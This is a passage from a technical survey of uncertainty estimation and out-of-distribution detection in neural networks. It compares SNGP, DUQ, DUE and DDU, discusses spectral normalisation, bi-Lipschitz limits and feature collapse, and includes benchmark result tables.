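Liu and colleagues tested SNGP with and without each of its two parts. The table gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. The detection scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, which also reach 1 for perfect detection but are not comparable with AUROC:

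| Method | Accuracy on corrupted images | Calibration error on corrupted images | Detecting SVHN | Detecting CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 72.9% | 0.153 | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 72.5% | 0.178 | 0.974 | 0.859 |
| Gaussian process only | 71.7% | 0.175 | 0.976 | 0.887 |
| SNGP (both) | 74.6% | 0.090 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| DUQ | 71.6% | 0.183 | 0.973 | 0.854 |
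| Ensemble of ten networks | 77.9% | 0.087 | 0.964 | 0.888 |

Spectral normalisation alone improved detection of unfamiliar inputs but worsened calibration on corrupted images. When Liu and colleagues added it to a network with a Gaussian process head, it nearly halved the calibration error. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, it again raised the error with an ordinary head (from 0.239 to 0.272) and lowered it with a Gaussian process head (from 0.166 to 0.117). The constraint thus improved calibration only with the Gaussian process head, which uses distances between features.

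Later results were less favourable to SNGP. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, also trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN. SNGP's AUROC was 0.940, against 0.932 for an ordinary network, a difference within the standard errors.

### Why DUQ's inventors changed to spectral normalisation

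In the same 2021 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues replaced their gradient penalty with spectral normalisation and residual connections. They found that the penalty was slow and only a soft constraint, and that its effect and the stability of training depended on λ. DUQ took 3.5 times as long to train as an ordinary network. Their new method, DUE, took about 3% longer per epoch and reached an AUROC of 0.958. They also considered reversible networks, which can guarantee both limits but need much more memory and can be hard to train.

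Liu and colleagues also object that, in residual networks, pushing the slope of x + g(x) towards 1 can push g towards zero, so that the block just copies its input.

Others also had trouble with DUQ on larger tasks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that a ResNet-50 with DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Training succeeded after a switch to spectral normalisation and careful tuning, which suggests that the penalty was at fault. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) found that their DUQ networks also failed on CIFAR-100. But they attribute this to the class reference points, which become noisy when each class has few images.

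DUE keeps a Gaussian process head but approximates it with a small set of learned reference points in feature space. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show that training such a head with an unconstrained embedding encourages collapse, because the training objective improves when features line up. An earlier method of this kind, SV-DKL, had an AUROC of 0.498 with an unconstrained embedding, no better than chance, and 0.959 with a constrained one. The unconstrained embedding was a VGG-19 and the constrained one a Wide ResNet, so the change of architecture could explain part of the gain.

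DUE also limits batch normalisation, but SNGP does not. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that 95% of the batch normalisation factors in ordinary Wide ResNets exceeded 1 and some reached about 12.

DUE was also tested on a medical task, predicting how much a treatment would help each patient. When the distribution of patients changed, handing a random half of the cases to an expert left an average error of 1.63 on the rest. Handing over the half with the highest uncertainty instead reduced the error to 1.05. For an ensemble of five networks, the same switch reduced the error from 1.74 to 1.19. The uncertainty was clearly useful under shift, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the constraint from that of the Gaussian process.

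### The missing lower limit

The lower limit for residual blocks does not cover the networks in most of these experiments. One reason, given by Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, is that the networks typically allow spectral norms of 3 to 6, because stricter limits reduce accuracy. The lower limit requires a Lipschitz constant below 1, and a block that may stretch by 3 can compute g(x) = −x.

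The second reason is that image classifiers have fewer features than input values. Smith and colleagues prove that no map from a space to one of lower dimension can be bi-Lipschitz. For a CIFAR image and 640 features, the Jacobian has at least 2,432 perpendicular directions in which a small step leaves the features unchanged to first order. Many tiny steps in such directions can lead to an image far from the original with nearly the same features. Their search algorithm found such images for trained networks.

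The theorem concerns the whole input space, but real images fill only a small part of it. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) uses this fact by constraining the decoder instead of the encoder. A decoder maps few dimensions to many, so it can keep points apart. The encoder that inverts it then has upper and lower bounds on how much it changes distances between the decoder's outputs. These bounds do not apply elsewhere in the input space, where unfamiliar inputs may lie.

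Smith and colleagues suggest that the networks preserve coarse differences between images instead of all distances. A convolution that reduces resolution is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by dropping pixels, which makes some fine patterns indistinguishable but can preserve broad ones. Smith and colleagues prove that a residual block with α < 1 keeps a minimum distance between the blurred versions of two images if the images differ mostly at a coarse scale.

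They then checked pairs of clothing images to see whether g shrank the coarse differences, as the argument requires. With α below 1, it did so for every pair in all four blocks tested. With a spectral limit of 6, the rates in successive blocks were 95%, 92%, 100% and 100%, and with no normalisation they were 100%, 86%, 100% and 100%. This may explain why residual networks rarely collapse on natural images, but not why spectral normalisation would help, since a limit of 6 barely changed the overall rate.

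### Knowing when a prediction is wrong

Recognising an unfamiliar image is different from recognising a wrong prediction. Postels and colleagues tested how well models do the second under gradually increasing shifts. They call this calibration, but they measure the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones, which depends on the ranking of the confidence scores, not their size.

Besides DUQ and SNGP, they tested DDU, the method of *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). DDU trains a spectrally normalised residual network, fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and treats inputs in regions of low density as unfamiliar. Its developers report that it performs on par with ensembles, and *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) builds on the same combination. The table compares these methods with three simpler ones. The last two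 columns concern networks that label every pixel of a street scene:

| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted street photographs | Simulated dusk and rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (softmax entropy) | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout during prediction | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
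| DUQ | 0.773 | Did not converge | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU did worse than the ordinary network everywhere, and worse than chance on simulated dusk and rain. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beats the ordinary network, but it scored slightly lower than that network on dusk and rain. SNGP's advantage over DDU fits the way each method measures uncertainty. DDU's uncertainty score depends only on where the features lie, so it rises on a darkened street even where the network labels the road correctly. SNGP combines the distance from the training data with the class scores. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on SNGP, argues that uncertainty should reflect both the distance from the training data and the distance from the decision boundary.

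Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of each constraint in small networks trained on MNIST and tested on rotated digits. In DUQ, stronger penalties were associated with worse rankings of predictions (correlation −0.83). For spectral normalisation, the correlation was positive in SNGP (0.58) but negative in DDU (−0.30). Postels and colleagues suspect that Euclidean distances between images are not meaningful enough for such constraints to work reliably.

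However, their results for DUQ are weak evidence against its penalty. They chose each strength by the lowest validation loss, and the best weight for DUQ's penalty was 0 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Choosing this way tends to rule out a penalty that improves detection but slightly lowers accuracy.

### Pretrained encoders

Pretraining on varied data can provide features that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones without any Lipschitz constraint. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) measures the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. With pretrained features and a nearest-neighbour rule, the detector wrongly accepted only 0.9% of images from a different domain, but 79.7% of images of new classes from the same domain.

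Fine-tuning can bring the collapse back. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on a single domain wrongly accepted 38.9% of images from other domains. *Domain Feature Collapse* attributes this to the training objective, which favours discarding information about the domain when all training images come from the same one. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) also finds that supervised training on one domain leaves the features varying in very few directions.

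One could therefore apply the constraint during fine-tuning. The SNGP paper did so with BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, which had to recognise requests outside the 150 kinds it was fine-tuned on. The AUROC was 0.897 for the ordinary model, 0.941 with a Gaussian process head, and 0.969 with both that head and spectral normalisation. Because BERT contains self-attention, spectral normalisation again improved the result without guaranteeing a limit on the whole embedding.

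Mei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-101 to recognise 20 kinds of object, normalising its first nine layers as they did so. The share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted was lower than with the best earlier methods, by 11% on other ImageNet classes and by 54% on pictures of textures. They credit spectral normalisation for much of the improvement, although their method also scores inputs differently from some of its rivals. Dividing each matrix by its full norm allows α = 1, so even the normalised layers have no positive lower limit.

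Some kinds of collapse can help detection. In neural collapse, the features of each class shrink towards a single point late in training, which can make unfamiliar inputs easier to spot, provided they do not land in the same tight clusters. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) strengthens this effect in extra layers on top of the encoder and weakens it in the encoder itself. The extra layers separated familiar from unfamiliar images better, while the encoder's less collapsed features generalised better to new data.

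DUQ and DDU remain in use. The software toolkit *probly* (2026) includes both, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes them as providing high-quality uncertainty estimates from a single network. However, the ordinary networks they compete with have improved. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recent models have lower calibration errors than older ones even under severe shift, once their confidence has been adjusted after training. The adjustment helps mainly on familiar or mildly corrupted images, and it can make calibration worse under severe shift.
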